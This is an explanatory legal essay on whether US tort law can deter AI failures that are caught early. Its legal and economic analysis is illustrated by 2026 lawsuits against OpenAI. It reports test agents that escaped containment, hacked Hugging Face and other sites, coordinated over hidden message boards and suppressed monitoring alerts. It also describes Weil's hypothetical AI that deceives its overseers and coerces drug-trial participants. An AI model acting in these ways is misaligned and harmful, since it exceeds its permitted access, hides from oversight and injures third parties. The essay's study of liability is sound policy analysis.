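# Can lawsuits follow when a dangerous AI failure is caught early? Civil liability and its power to deter

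## How civil liability works, and four cases of AI failure caught early

Civil liability is the legal responsibility of a person or company to someone they have wronged. The injured party enforces it by suing, usually for money, whereas in a criminal case the state prosecutes and seeks punishment. In the United States, most suits over accidents, dangerous products and careless work fall under tort law. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as a car crash, medical malpractice or scratching a stranger's car with a key.

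People harmed by artificial intelligence turn to the same body of law. Some AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims, or use means, that nobody responsible for them wanted. Those responsible are the developer, which trained the system, and the deployer, which put it to use. They may be the same company. Sometimes a tester, an engineer or a victim notices the failure and stops it before it does far greater harm. Can anyone then sue over the disaster that did not happen? And would the prospect of such suits keep a company from deploying a system whose alignment it doubts?

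### What a plaintiff has to prove

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law. Judges built most of it case by case, though legislatures can override them by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies at least three purposes of tort law: to compensate people for wrongful injuries, to deter conduct that may cause harm, and to punish.

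The most common tort is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone. The person suing, the plaintiff, ordinarily has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached that duty (for instance, by looking at a phone while driving), that the plaintiff suffered an injury of a kind that courts recognise, and that the breach caused the injury. Proving causation means showing both that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between the two is direct enough. Defendants are typically liable only for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated.

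In California, home to OpenAI and much of the litigation against it, the judge and jury decide different parts of a negligence claim. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the state's standard jury instruction, requires jurors to decide whether the defendant was negligent, whether the plaintiff was harmed, and whether the negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty at all. Judges start from a general duty of care toward everyone and make exceptions only where public policy clearly supports them. One exception covers "purely economic" losses, meaning financial losses that do not stem from an injury to a person or physical damage to property. In a 2019 decision about a gas leak, the California Supreme Court held that the gas company had no tort duty to guard against such losses.

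Jurors measure breach against what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the same circumstances, but they consider only a narrow range of the defendant's choices. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. He explains that a court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians or whether a smaller car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, so a plaintiff could fault a developer for skipping a standard precaution, but hardly for building the system at all.

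In a product liability case, the plaintiff does not have to prove that the seller was careless. She has to show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was already defective at the time, and that the defect injured her. The defect may be in manufacture, when one item departs from its specification, in the design, or in a missing warning. In an interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that design is the likelier ground for AI. He described the test as whether some reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which brings back much of the weighing of costs and benefits in a negligence case. A company that uses its own system without selling it falls outside product liability, and whether an AI system is a product or a service is open to argument. An injured customer can also sue the maker for negligence in designing or supplying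 the product. California has a separate jury instruction for that claim, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025).

Strict liability, in its fullest form, makes a defendant pay for harm no matter how careful the defendant was. Weil's examples are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Courts call such activities abnormally dangerous, meaning that they are uncommon and expose others to large risks even when everybody takes care. The liability covers harm that comes from the danger itself, such as injuries from flying rubble or a bite. A judge decides whether an activity qualifies. Weil wants courts to include the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems, though he told Filan that he did not expect them to do so on their own. Even if they did, a plaintiff would still have to prove an injury, though not carelessness.

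### What a court can order

A plaintiff who wins can usually recover compensatory damages, money to make up for the loss. Someone who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a house owes its owner $3,000. Compensation can also cover pain and suffering, which has no set dollar value, so juries have to decide the amount.

In exceptional cases, courts award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish the defendant and discourage others. Under long-standing doctrine, the defendant must have acted with malice or recklessness, which is much worse than ordinary negligence. Constitutional due process also limits how far punitive damages may exceed the compensation.

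An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Unlike damages, which compensate for past harm, an injunction controls what the defendant does next, so it suits cases where the worst has not yet happened. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, a nonprofit sued for an order barring the agents from accessing other people's computers without permission, according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*. The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) quotes a broader request from Florida's attorney general, who asked a court to forbid the company to develop new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party.

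### Why liability might make a company careful, and where that stops

The case for using lawsuits to control risk comes from economics. When a developer sells an AI system, the price reflects what the system is worth to the developer and the customer, but not the chance that it will injure somebody else. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction a negative externality, and they expect companies to take too much risk when other people bear it. Making the developer pay for the injury moves the cost back to the party that can reduce the risk.

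Suppose a further round of testing costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $50 million injury to outsiders from 10 percent to 2 percent. The testing then prevents $4 million of expected harm, twice its cost. A developer that expects to pay for the injury in full has good reason to run the tests, but one that will never have to pay saves $2 million by skipping them. Skipping them also saves money if victims would collect only a quarter of their losses, because the tests would then reduce the developer's expected damages by just $1 million. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* therefore sets a target for Weil's scheme that those who create and deploy AI systems should expect to pay out roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

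For pollution, economists often prefer a tax to lawsuits, because every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular chimney. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks the opposite is true of AI. It is hard to measure in advance how dangerous a system is, but once it hurts someone, the injury can often be traced to that system and the people behind it. Liability also makes the developer, which knows its system best, find out which precautions work, so the government doesn't have to.

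Weil wrote that essay in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who give tort law a smaller role. They see it mostly as a stopgap until regulators act, partly because they think it cannot deal adequately with very large harms.

Weil agrees with them about existing law. Nobody can sue over human extinction or collect a judgment after a catastrophe that has brought down the courts. Much smaller disasters raise the same difficulty. If a system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and deaths beyond the point of bankruptcy would cost the company nothing more. A developer with $10 billion that runs a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster imposes $1 billion of expected harm on the world, but can expect to pay at most $10 million. Weil calls risks of this size uninsurable.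 *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his longer paper, puts most of the expected harm from AI in scenarios where no court could practically enforce an award.

So liability can discourage the largest disasters only through lawsuits over smaller, earlier failures, when there are still plaintiffs, courts and a defendant able to pay. Weil proposes that juries in these cases add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. He concedes that this would help little if companies do not expect smaller failures to come first.

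### Four cases

The four cases below show how the rules apply to fixed facts. They differ in how far the failure got and in who lost what.

In Case A, the developer's own tests show that a system deceives the people who operate it, but the system has affected nobody outside the company. A partial parallel is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to delay its model GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, although the company spoke of unauthorised behaviour rather than deceit, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

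In case B, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) enters an outside firm's computers. People stop it within days, and the firm then pays for an investigation and repairs. This resembles the Hugging Face intrusion, where the activity inside the company's systems lasted about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

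In Case C, which puts lives at risk, an agent gains the means to cut the power to a hospital, but somebody stops it before it does and nobody is hurt. The outages that hit American companies and the Federal Aviation Administration in November 2026 are not an example of this, despite speculation that a superintelligent system caused them. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) lists the explanations offered so far: a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

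Weil devised Case D. An AI system running a clinical trial for a risky new drug cannot find enough volunteers honestly. Instead of reporting the problem, it recruits people through deception and coercion and hides this from its overseers. A few hundred participants fall ill from the drug. (Weil said "a few hundred people" when speaking to Filan; his 2024 essay assumes 100 participants and $100,000 of harm to each.) The same fault might have done far more harm, because a system willing to deceive its overseers for one trial might instead have behaved well until it had the chance to do something more ambitious.

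Weil acknowledges that how much worse the outcome could have been is open to dispute. The system may have had no goals beyond its trial, in which case a larger disaster was never likely. Weil grants that if the deployer could show it had good reason beforehand to be confident of this, it may not have risked such a disaster. He doubts that many deployers could show this.

### What "caught early" can mean

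People say that a failure was caught early when they mean quite different things, and the difference matters to anyone thinking of suing.

"Caught early" may mean that someone stopped the failure before it injured anybody, as in cases A and C. A real instance occurred in July 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, the agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs. One tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

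Or they may mean that the failure did some damage, but far less than it could have, as in cases B and D. That damage can still be serious for the people harmed, such as the patients in case D. In these cases, people have losses of their own that they can describe to a court and estimate in money.

"Caught early" can also mean that the company found the failure before the public heard of it, whether or not anyone was hurt. The fault in case A might never become public. The firm in case B might not know it had an intruder, or might know about the intruder but not whose it was. Real incidents have stayed out of view for months. On 18 July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, and the company disclosed it on 9 October. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them,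 according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026). In May and June AI agents tried to hack Library and Archives Canada and apparently failed. Transluce, an outside research group, reported the attempts to the Canadian government on 28 September but could not say with confidence whose agents they were.

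## The 2026 lawsuits over OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into its computers. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose agents they were and could not identify the model they ran on. It had also gone to law enforcement, according to the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* On 21 July, OpenAI said that the agents were its own.

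### How a test became an intrusion

The agents had been working on an internal hacking test called ExploitGym, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test but meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway and entered Hugging Face's servers to look for data that would help them score better.

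The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) drew on two reports of 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by the research nonprofit METR, for the chronology in its complaint against OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the main dates. LASST alleges that by 26 May agents had reached the internet through internal software, which they were also using as a hidden message board. On 26 June they took administrator control of the software. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents soon had a new message board.

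OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 10 and 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from a small foothold to administrator access across several groups of servers. About 1,200 agents used a hidden channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to LASST's figures in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

The first week of July could matter a good deal in court. OpenAI presumably knew by 5 July that something was wrong with the software, since it had taken the software offline. But it may not have known that its own agents had reached the internet, and LASST's chronology does not show how much OpenAI's staff understood when they restarted the tests.

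The known damage was modest. Hugging Face said the agents opened five customer datasets but did not affect other models, applications or software packages, the Vietnamese daily SGGP reported in *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026). LASST alleges that the servers also disclosed confidential information, including credentials for Hugging Face's live systems. An intruder with administrator access could probably have done much worse.

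Hugging Face still had to clean up, which included reviewing more than 17,000 recorded actions. The commercial AI tools it tried first blocked requests to analyse the attacker's code because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The company then ran a Chinese open model on its own servers, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Hugging Face's position is close to that of the firm in case B.

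### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, made his demands in public instead. He asked OpenAI to release the complete records of what the agents did so that researchers everywhere could study them, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's users could build defences against such attacks. OpenAI had publicly committed to neither when The Next Web reported the demands in late July.

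Delangue's statements suggest he wanted OpenAI's cooperation more than a judgment against it. On the day OpenAI came forward, he praised its help with the investigation and said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

A lawsuit would also have been a clumsy way for Delangue to get what he wanted. A court would have based compensation on Hugging Face's own losses, whereas he wanted resources for everyone who uses the platform. Suing might have forced OpenAI to hand over the agents' records as evidence, but not to publish them for the world's researchers.

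LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, offered a less friendly explanation. He told *WIRED* that his group went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was doing nothing, which he attributed to "structural reasons". Bot Mutiny quotes the phrase without explaining it. He may have meant that a platform for sharing AI models cannot risk falling out with the companies that make them, though that is a guess. Hugging Face did take sides to some extent. The day after Delangue made his demands, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance to promote open models for cyber defence, with Hugging Face as a founding member and OpenAI absent.

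Whatever the reason, the party with the clearest loss did not sue, so the only plaintiffs were those who had suffered much less or were suing on the public's behalf.

### The nonprofit's suit

LASST, which is based in New York, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation on 29 September in San Francisco Superior Court. It represents itself alongside the law firm Gerstein Harrow. Constantin notes that CNBC reported this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its own rogue systems.

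The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. LASST argues that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful because it violated the state's computer-intrusion statute. It claims that OpenAI's officers or employees caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST says they did this by switching off the agents' cyber guardrails and setting them tasks they could not solve in the intended way. It also cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously.

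Its argument about unfairness is more general. LASST accuses OpenAI of leaving other people to bear the cost of its unsafe decisions, and alludes to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. Economists would call this cost a negative externality, and LASST argues that imposing it on others breaches business law. LASST claims that it was itself injured because its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public on the hack.

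Some of the evidence comes from the agents' own words. METR found that some agents described their conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical", yet made no attempt to notify a human. Another agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking", according to an OpenAI blog post that LASST cites.

This evidence could help either side. OpenAI can argue that the agents were plainly exceeding their task, so nobody at the company had asked for the break-in. LASST can reply that the warnings appeared in text that OpenAI could have monitored. After the hack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers thought important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. That admission would be more useful to a plaintiff trying to prove carelessness than anything the agents wrote.

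LASST is asking for injunctions and its legal fees, but not damages. One injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through agents it develops or uses. Whitmer told Lotz that he hoped an injunction would lead OpenAI and its competitors to change how they develop models.

OpenAI called the hack a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". According to the National Law Review, the company has defended itself by pointing to its technical report, a slowdown in development and its decision to hold back a model that did not meet its safety standards.

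### Florida's request to halt new models

Florida had gone to court a day earlier, on 28 September, with a much more ambitious request. This was a motion in a case that the state had begun on 1 June, as WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) shows, although the National Law Review described it as a second new suit. The case is before the Circuit Court of the Tenth Judicial Circuit in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants.

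The June case was chiefly about ChatGPT and its users. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused OpenAI of marketing the chatbot to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. He sued after prosecutors reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of killing two people in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida wants damages, an injunction, the company's gains from the alleged wrongs, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

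The hacks gave Uthmeier a reason to seek court orders before trial. His motion cites the Hugging Face break-in and several dozen others that had come to light by 25 September, including attempts on the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. He wants the judge to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. His other requests concern ChatGPT. They would bar OpenAI from offering it to minors in Florida, collecting young children's data without parental consent, claiming that it is safe or accurate, letting it feign human feelings, and using tricks to prolong conversations.

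Uthmeier also cited against Altman his own statement to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September that companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case for keeping them under human control. According to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, Uthmeier called his motion a rare one that the defendants had publicly endorsed, and he invited Altman to join it.

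OpenAI replied that it had paused training of its most capable models the previous Friday and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It said governments have a role in setting safety standards and offered to work with Florida on rules for the whole industry, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

Both sides accepted that training should wait for better safeguards, so they were closer than their language suggests. But OpenAI's pause lets OpenAI decide when the safeguards are good enough, while Florida's order would cover every new model and give that decision to someone outside the company.

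The request also fits poorly with the rest of the case. Even if Florida proves wrongdoing in ChatGPT's treatment of teenagers, it would need further evidence to connect that wrongdoing to agents that broke into other people's computers during internal tests.

### California's suit

Other states had begun collecting evidence well before this. In early August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird directed OpenAI to preserve everything it had on the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed the company. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

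His 31-page complaint makes two claims. The first, under the Unfair Competition Law, alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. The second is that the company's testing practices are a public nuisance, which in California means a nuisance that affects a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports his argument that the risks of unsafe testing to companies, public bodies and people online outweigh its benefits to society. He has raised the possibility of cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and financial institutions, so his case, unlike Hugging Face's potential claim, is largely about harm that has not happened.

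The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SGGP reported that the company had made only 27 of these incidents public. Bonta's office has called them "cyber incidents", which may go further than the admission, since an agent can escape its controls in a test without breaking into anything. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

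Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 80 were serious without details from OpenAI, and Bonta accuses the company of withholding those details. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

Bonta dismisses talk of rogue AI and argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Delangue and OpenAI had both called the event unprecedented. Security researchers had blamed OpenAI's apparent failure to set up the test environment properly, and The Next Web suggested that if the cause was a human mistake of this kind, the company would owe an apology rather than a $100 million fund.

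In court, however, an ordinary mistake in configuring a test may help a plaintiff more than an event no one could have expected, because it is hard to blame anyone for something unforeseeable. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* claims that OpenAI had co-written a paper predicting this behaviour. If so, Bonta has an even stronger case that it was foreseeable.

OpenAI has supplied further material for the case against it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the company called the hack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. In early October it also disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI may deserve credit for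 its transparency, but these statements make it harder for the company to claim surprise if something similar happens again.

Press accounts disagree about whether California is seeking damages. KPBS reported that the state had asked for "monetary damages", but the more detailed list in IBTimes UK doesn't include them. It lists injunctions, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, disgorgement (giving up profits from the alleged misconduct) and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) likewise mentions profits and a change in practices, so KPBS probably used "damages" loosely to mean penalties. The penalties depend on the number of violations, not on anyone's losses.

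Those penalties could be small. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, less than half of one percent of what Delangue had asked for. The sum would grow if the court counted every person who relied on a misleading statement about safety. Disgorgement could also be worth far more, but the state would have to show which profits came from the misconduct. That would be hard for an experimental model in an internal test, because it has no customers.

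OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He cited the company's reports, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions, and he promised to keep working with Bonta's office.

### Incidents elsewhere

Pusateri has a point about the other laboratories. Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems hacked into places they should not have, KPBS reported. In October, the AI company Cohere said Qwen3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

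OpenAI's own list of incidents is nonetheless long. In May its agents attacked RubyGems, which distributes software packages. In June an agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites that month. The National Law Review also describes more than 16,500 scans of a United Nations website. On 20 July, the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described how a different unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

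The federal government has so far investigated but not sued. At the end of September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential harm to consumers.

### What no court has decided

By 17 November no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had violated California law or created a public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK. Florida's motion was still pending when FOX 13 reported on it in late September. Seven weeks later, the Associated Press covered California's suit and mentioned no order halting OpenAI's work.

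No judge in these cases has yet decided whether an agent's break-in counts as the company's own act when no employee directed it, or whether a nonprofit can sue because it spent time explaining somebody else's hack. The judges also have not decided whether testing that endangers the public is a nuisance before it injures anyone, or whether a court should stop a company from building its next model.

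OpenAI also faces more familiar suits from at least eight states, which allege that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults, in some cases by coaching people to kill themselves or others. British Columbia has sued over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Those plaintiffs may struggle to prove that a chatbot caused a death, but they can point to people who were hurt, while the only harm LASST can show is its staff's lost hours.

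## Whether being put at risk is an injury one can sue for

LASST says it knows of no autonomous agent that has hacked it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Most people whom OpenAI's agents might have harmed are in the same position. They were put at risk, but the risk passed without causing them a loss they could put a price on.

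It is hard to sue over a dangerous AI failure that is caught early. A plaintiff needs standing, the right to bring a particular claim in a particular court, which usually requires that she was injured herself. She also needs a legal ground that treats what happened to her as damage. A person who was only endangered may have neither.

### The federal rule

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court takes this to mean that a plaintiff must show a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant probably caused and a court could probably remedy.

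In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the US Supreme Court considered how imminent a threatened injury must be for someone to sue over it. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a statute that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad, fearing that it would pick up their calls and emails to foreign contacts. The Court ruled 5–4 that they had no standing, because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". For the injury to occur, the government would have had to target those particular contacts, rely on this statute rather than another power, win a special court's approval, succeed in the interception, and catch the plaintiffs' side of the conversation.

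The plaintiffs also pointed to money they had already spent, such as on flights abroad to talk in person. The majority held that people cannot create standing by spending money out of fear of a harm that is not certainly impending. A company that overhauled its security after reading about Hugging Face, without any sign that an agent had approached it, would probably lack standing for the same reason. In other cases the Court has accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, which is easier to show but still requires more than worry.

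The plaintiffs in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) had certainly been put at risk. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of suspected terrorists and other criminals. Sergio Ramirez found out when a car dealer refused to sell to him. He sued for himself and a class of 8,185 people, and a jury awarded them about $60 million.

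The Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of them had standing to claim damages for the false alerts. As the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021) explains, TransUnion had sent those people's reports to potential creditors, and the Court likened this to the injury in a defamation case. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but no creditor saw it. They argued that a creditor might have seen it, but the Court rejected this because a mere risk of future harm does not support a claim for damages, according to Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021).

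Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote the opinion, compared these people to a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. If she gets home safely, she has no grounds to sue. He left open whether people could sue when exposure to a risk causes a separate harm, such as emotional distress. But the 6,332 people had not shown that they knew about the alerts, and the patients in case C may never learn how close they came to a power cut.

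The rule is looser for injunctions. Alston & Bird's *Supreme Court Hardens Concrete Injury* (2021) notes that plaintiffs must show standing separately for each remedy, and that an imminent and substantial risk can be enough for an order to prevent the harm. A firm that caught an agent probing its network might therefore get an order to stop the probing, but no damages. Once the agent has been shut down, the firm would have to show that another attempt was likely.

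The rule binds Congress too. Beske (2026), in *Article III's Constraints on the Legislative Power*, criticises *TransUnion* for this. She describes a 2003 statute that forbids shops to print more than the last five digits of a card number on a receipt and lets customers claim up to $1,000 for a violation. Congress wanted to stop identity theft before it happened, and customers were best placed to notice violations. Since *TransUnion*, nearly every federal court to consider such a claim has refused to hear it because nobody had yet stolen anything. A statute that promised $1,000 to everyone endangered by a misaligned AI system would run into the same problem.

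State courts do not have to follow Article III. Beske cites a 2025 decision in which a California appeal court let a borrower sue under a federal debt-collection statute without showing concrete harm. The Illinois Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion that November, and she thinks more states are moving towards the federal standard than away from it. The California decision matters here because LASST sued in a state court there.

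### Why tort law waits for damage

A plaintiff whose case a state court agrees to hear must still prove every element of her claim. Schwartz and Appel (2024), in *Tort Law's Present Injury Requirement*, call injury the traditional "linchpin" of tort liability, and Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, collect similar statements from various scholars. A few torts are exceptions. A landowner can sue a trespasser who did no damage, and a patient can sue a surgeon who operated without consent even if the operation went well. Negligence, the most likely claim after an AI accident, does require injury.

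In criminal law, someone who shoots at a neighbour and misses is guilty of attempted murder. Goldberg and Zipursky (2002), in *Unrealized Torts*, argue that tort law has no equivalent of an attempt, and that this follows from its purpose, which is to let people hold to account those who have wronged them. On their account, the wrong in negligence is carelessly injuring someone, so a person who was only put at risk has no wrong to sue over yet. They also reject the argument that the heightened risk is itself the injury, because the defendant's duty was to take care not to hurt people, and nobody has been hurt yet.

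Goldberg and Zipursky admit that their view is hard to reconcile with the standard economic account of tort law, in which damages exist to deter. If the law should discourage careless conduct, it seems odd for careless people to escape liability because they were lucky.

Whether people can sue over being put at risk may matter little for deterrence, as long as companies pay in full for the injuries they cause. Suppose each careless company has a one in a hundred chance of causing a $10 million injury. Courts could charge every such company $100,000, or charge $10 million only to those that injure someone. A company that can afford $10 million has the same expected cost either way. But no company could pay in full for an uninsurable risk, so leaving near misses unpunished would weaken deterrence there.

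### The philosophical case that risk is a harm

Some philosophers of law, including Claire Finkelstein in "Is Risk a Harm?" (2003), argue that exposure to risk is itself a harm. Finkelstein accepts that tort law awards no damages where nobody has been harmed. In her view, though, people have an interest in not being in danger, and anyone who endangers them sets back that interest immediately, whatever happens afterwards. Most people would pay something to remove a serious danger from their lives, which supports her view.

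In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on people harms them by taking away safe options. He compares it to laying a trap on a path. A walker who happens to go another way is not hurt, but she has lost a safe route. On this view, the agent in case C harmed the hospital's patients because, for as long as it could cut the power, they no longer had the option of a safe bed there.

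Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, objects that a risk may describe only what people do not know. On this view, if an engineer was always going to stop the agent in time, the patients were never going to lose power, and calling them endangered describes our ignorance rather than any change in their lives. Oberdiek answers that risk depends on the evidence available at the time, since people have to decide how to treat one another without knowing how things will turn out.

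That answer seems morally right, and few people would excuse a reckless developer because an engineer happened to be at her desk to catch the failure. But it is harder for a court to apply. Every driver puts every pedestrian at some risk, so judges would have to decide how much risk is too much, and then set damages for people who never knew they were in danger. Neither Finkelstein's argument nor Oberdiek's provides an amount. Judges would also have to decide whether a patient who did get hurt could claim twice, once for the danger and once for the injury.

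### Paying to find out how bad it is

Courts are more willing to help people when a danger has forced them to spend money. The best-developed example is medical monitoring, meaning regular tests for a disease that a toxic exposure might cause.

In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), four people living beside a landfill in Salinas, California, found toxic chemicals in their well water. Firestone's tyre factory had been sending waste there, against the landfill's rules. None of the four had cancer. The California Supreme Court held that people in their position could recover the cost of medical monitoring if medical experts showed that it was reasonable and that the exposure had made it necessary. Judges were to consider how heavy the exposure was, how toxic the chemicals were, how much the chance of disease had risen, how serious the disease was and whether early detection would help.

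The court was stricter about claims for fear. A plaintiff without a physical injury could recover for her fear of cancer only if she would more likely than not develop it. If the defendant had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, she needed only a serious and genuine fear based on an actual risk. A similar exception might help people whom an AI developer had knowingly endangered, but *Potter* was about chemicals in the body, and no court has applied it to AI.

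The US Supreme Court ruled differently in *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), under a federal statute on injuries to railway workers. Michael Buckley had worked amid asbestos dust in the tunnels of Grand Central Terminal for about an hour a day over three years. He too was healthy, and he asked for the cost of future check-ups. The Court refused to award it as a lump sum. It reasoned that tens of millions of Americans might have had exposures that justified some form of monitoring, and worried that compensating healthy people would leave less money for those who were sick.

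State courts remain divided on whether being put at risk is an injury one can sue for. Bexis (2023), a lawyer who writes from the defence side, surveys their decisions and quotes Alabama judges who refused to "stand Alabama tort law on its head" over what might happen in the future. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, has drafted a rule that would allow monitoring claims without a present injury. Schwartz and Appel oppose it as a break with tradition.

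Geistfeld (2024), in *The Equity of Tort Claims for Medical Monitoring*, defends such claims. He sees no principled reason to put existing harms ahead of future ones, and would make a negligent defendant pay for tests that reasonably reduce the danger. To leave more money for people who are already ill, he would subtract from the award whatever health insurance covers. His example is Fen-Phen, a combination of two diet drugs that could damage heart valves. The warnings did not mention this risk, and people who had taken the drugs needed repeated, expensive tests even if their hearts were sound. Participants in case D who took the trial drug and still feel well are in much the same position.

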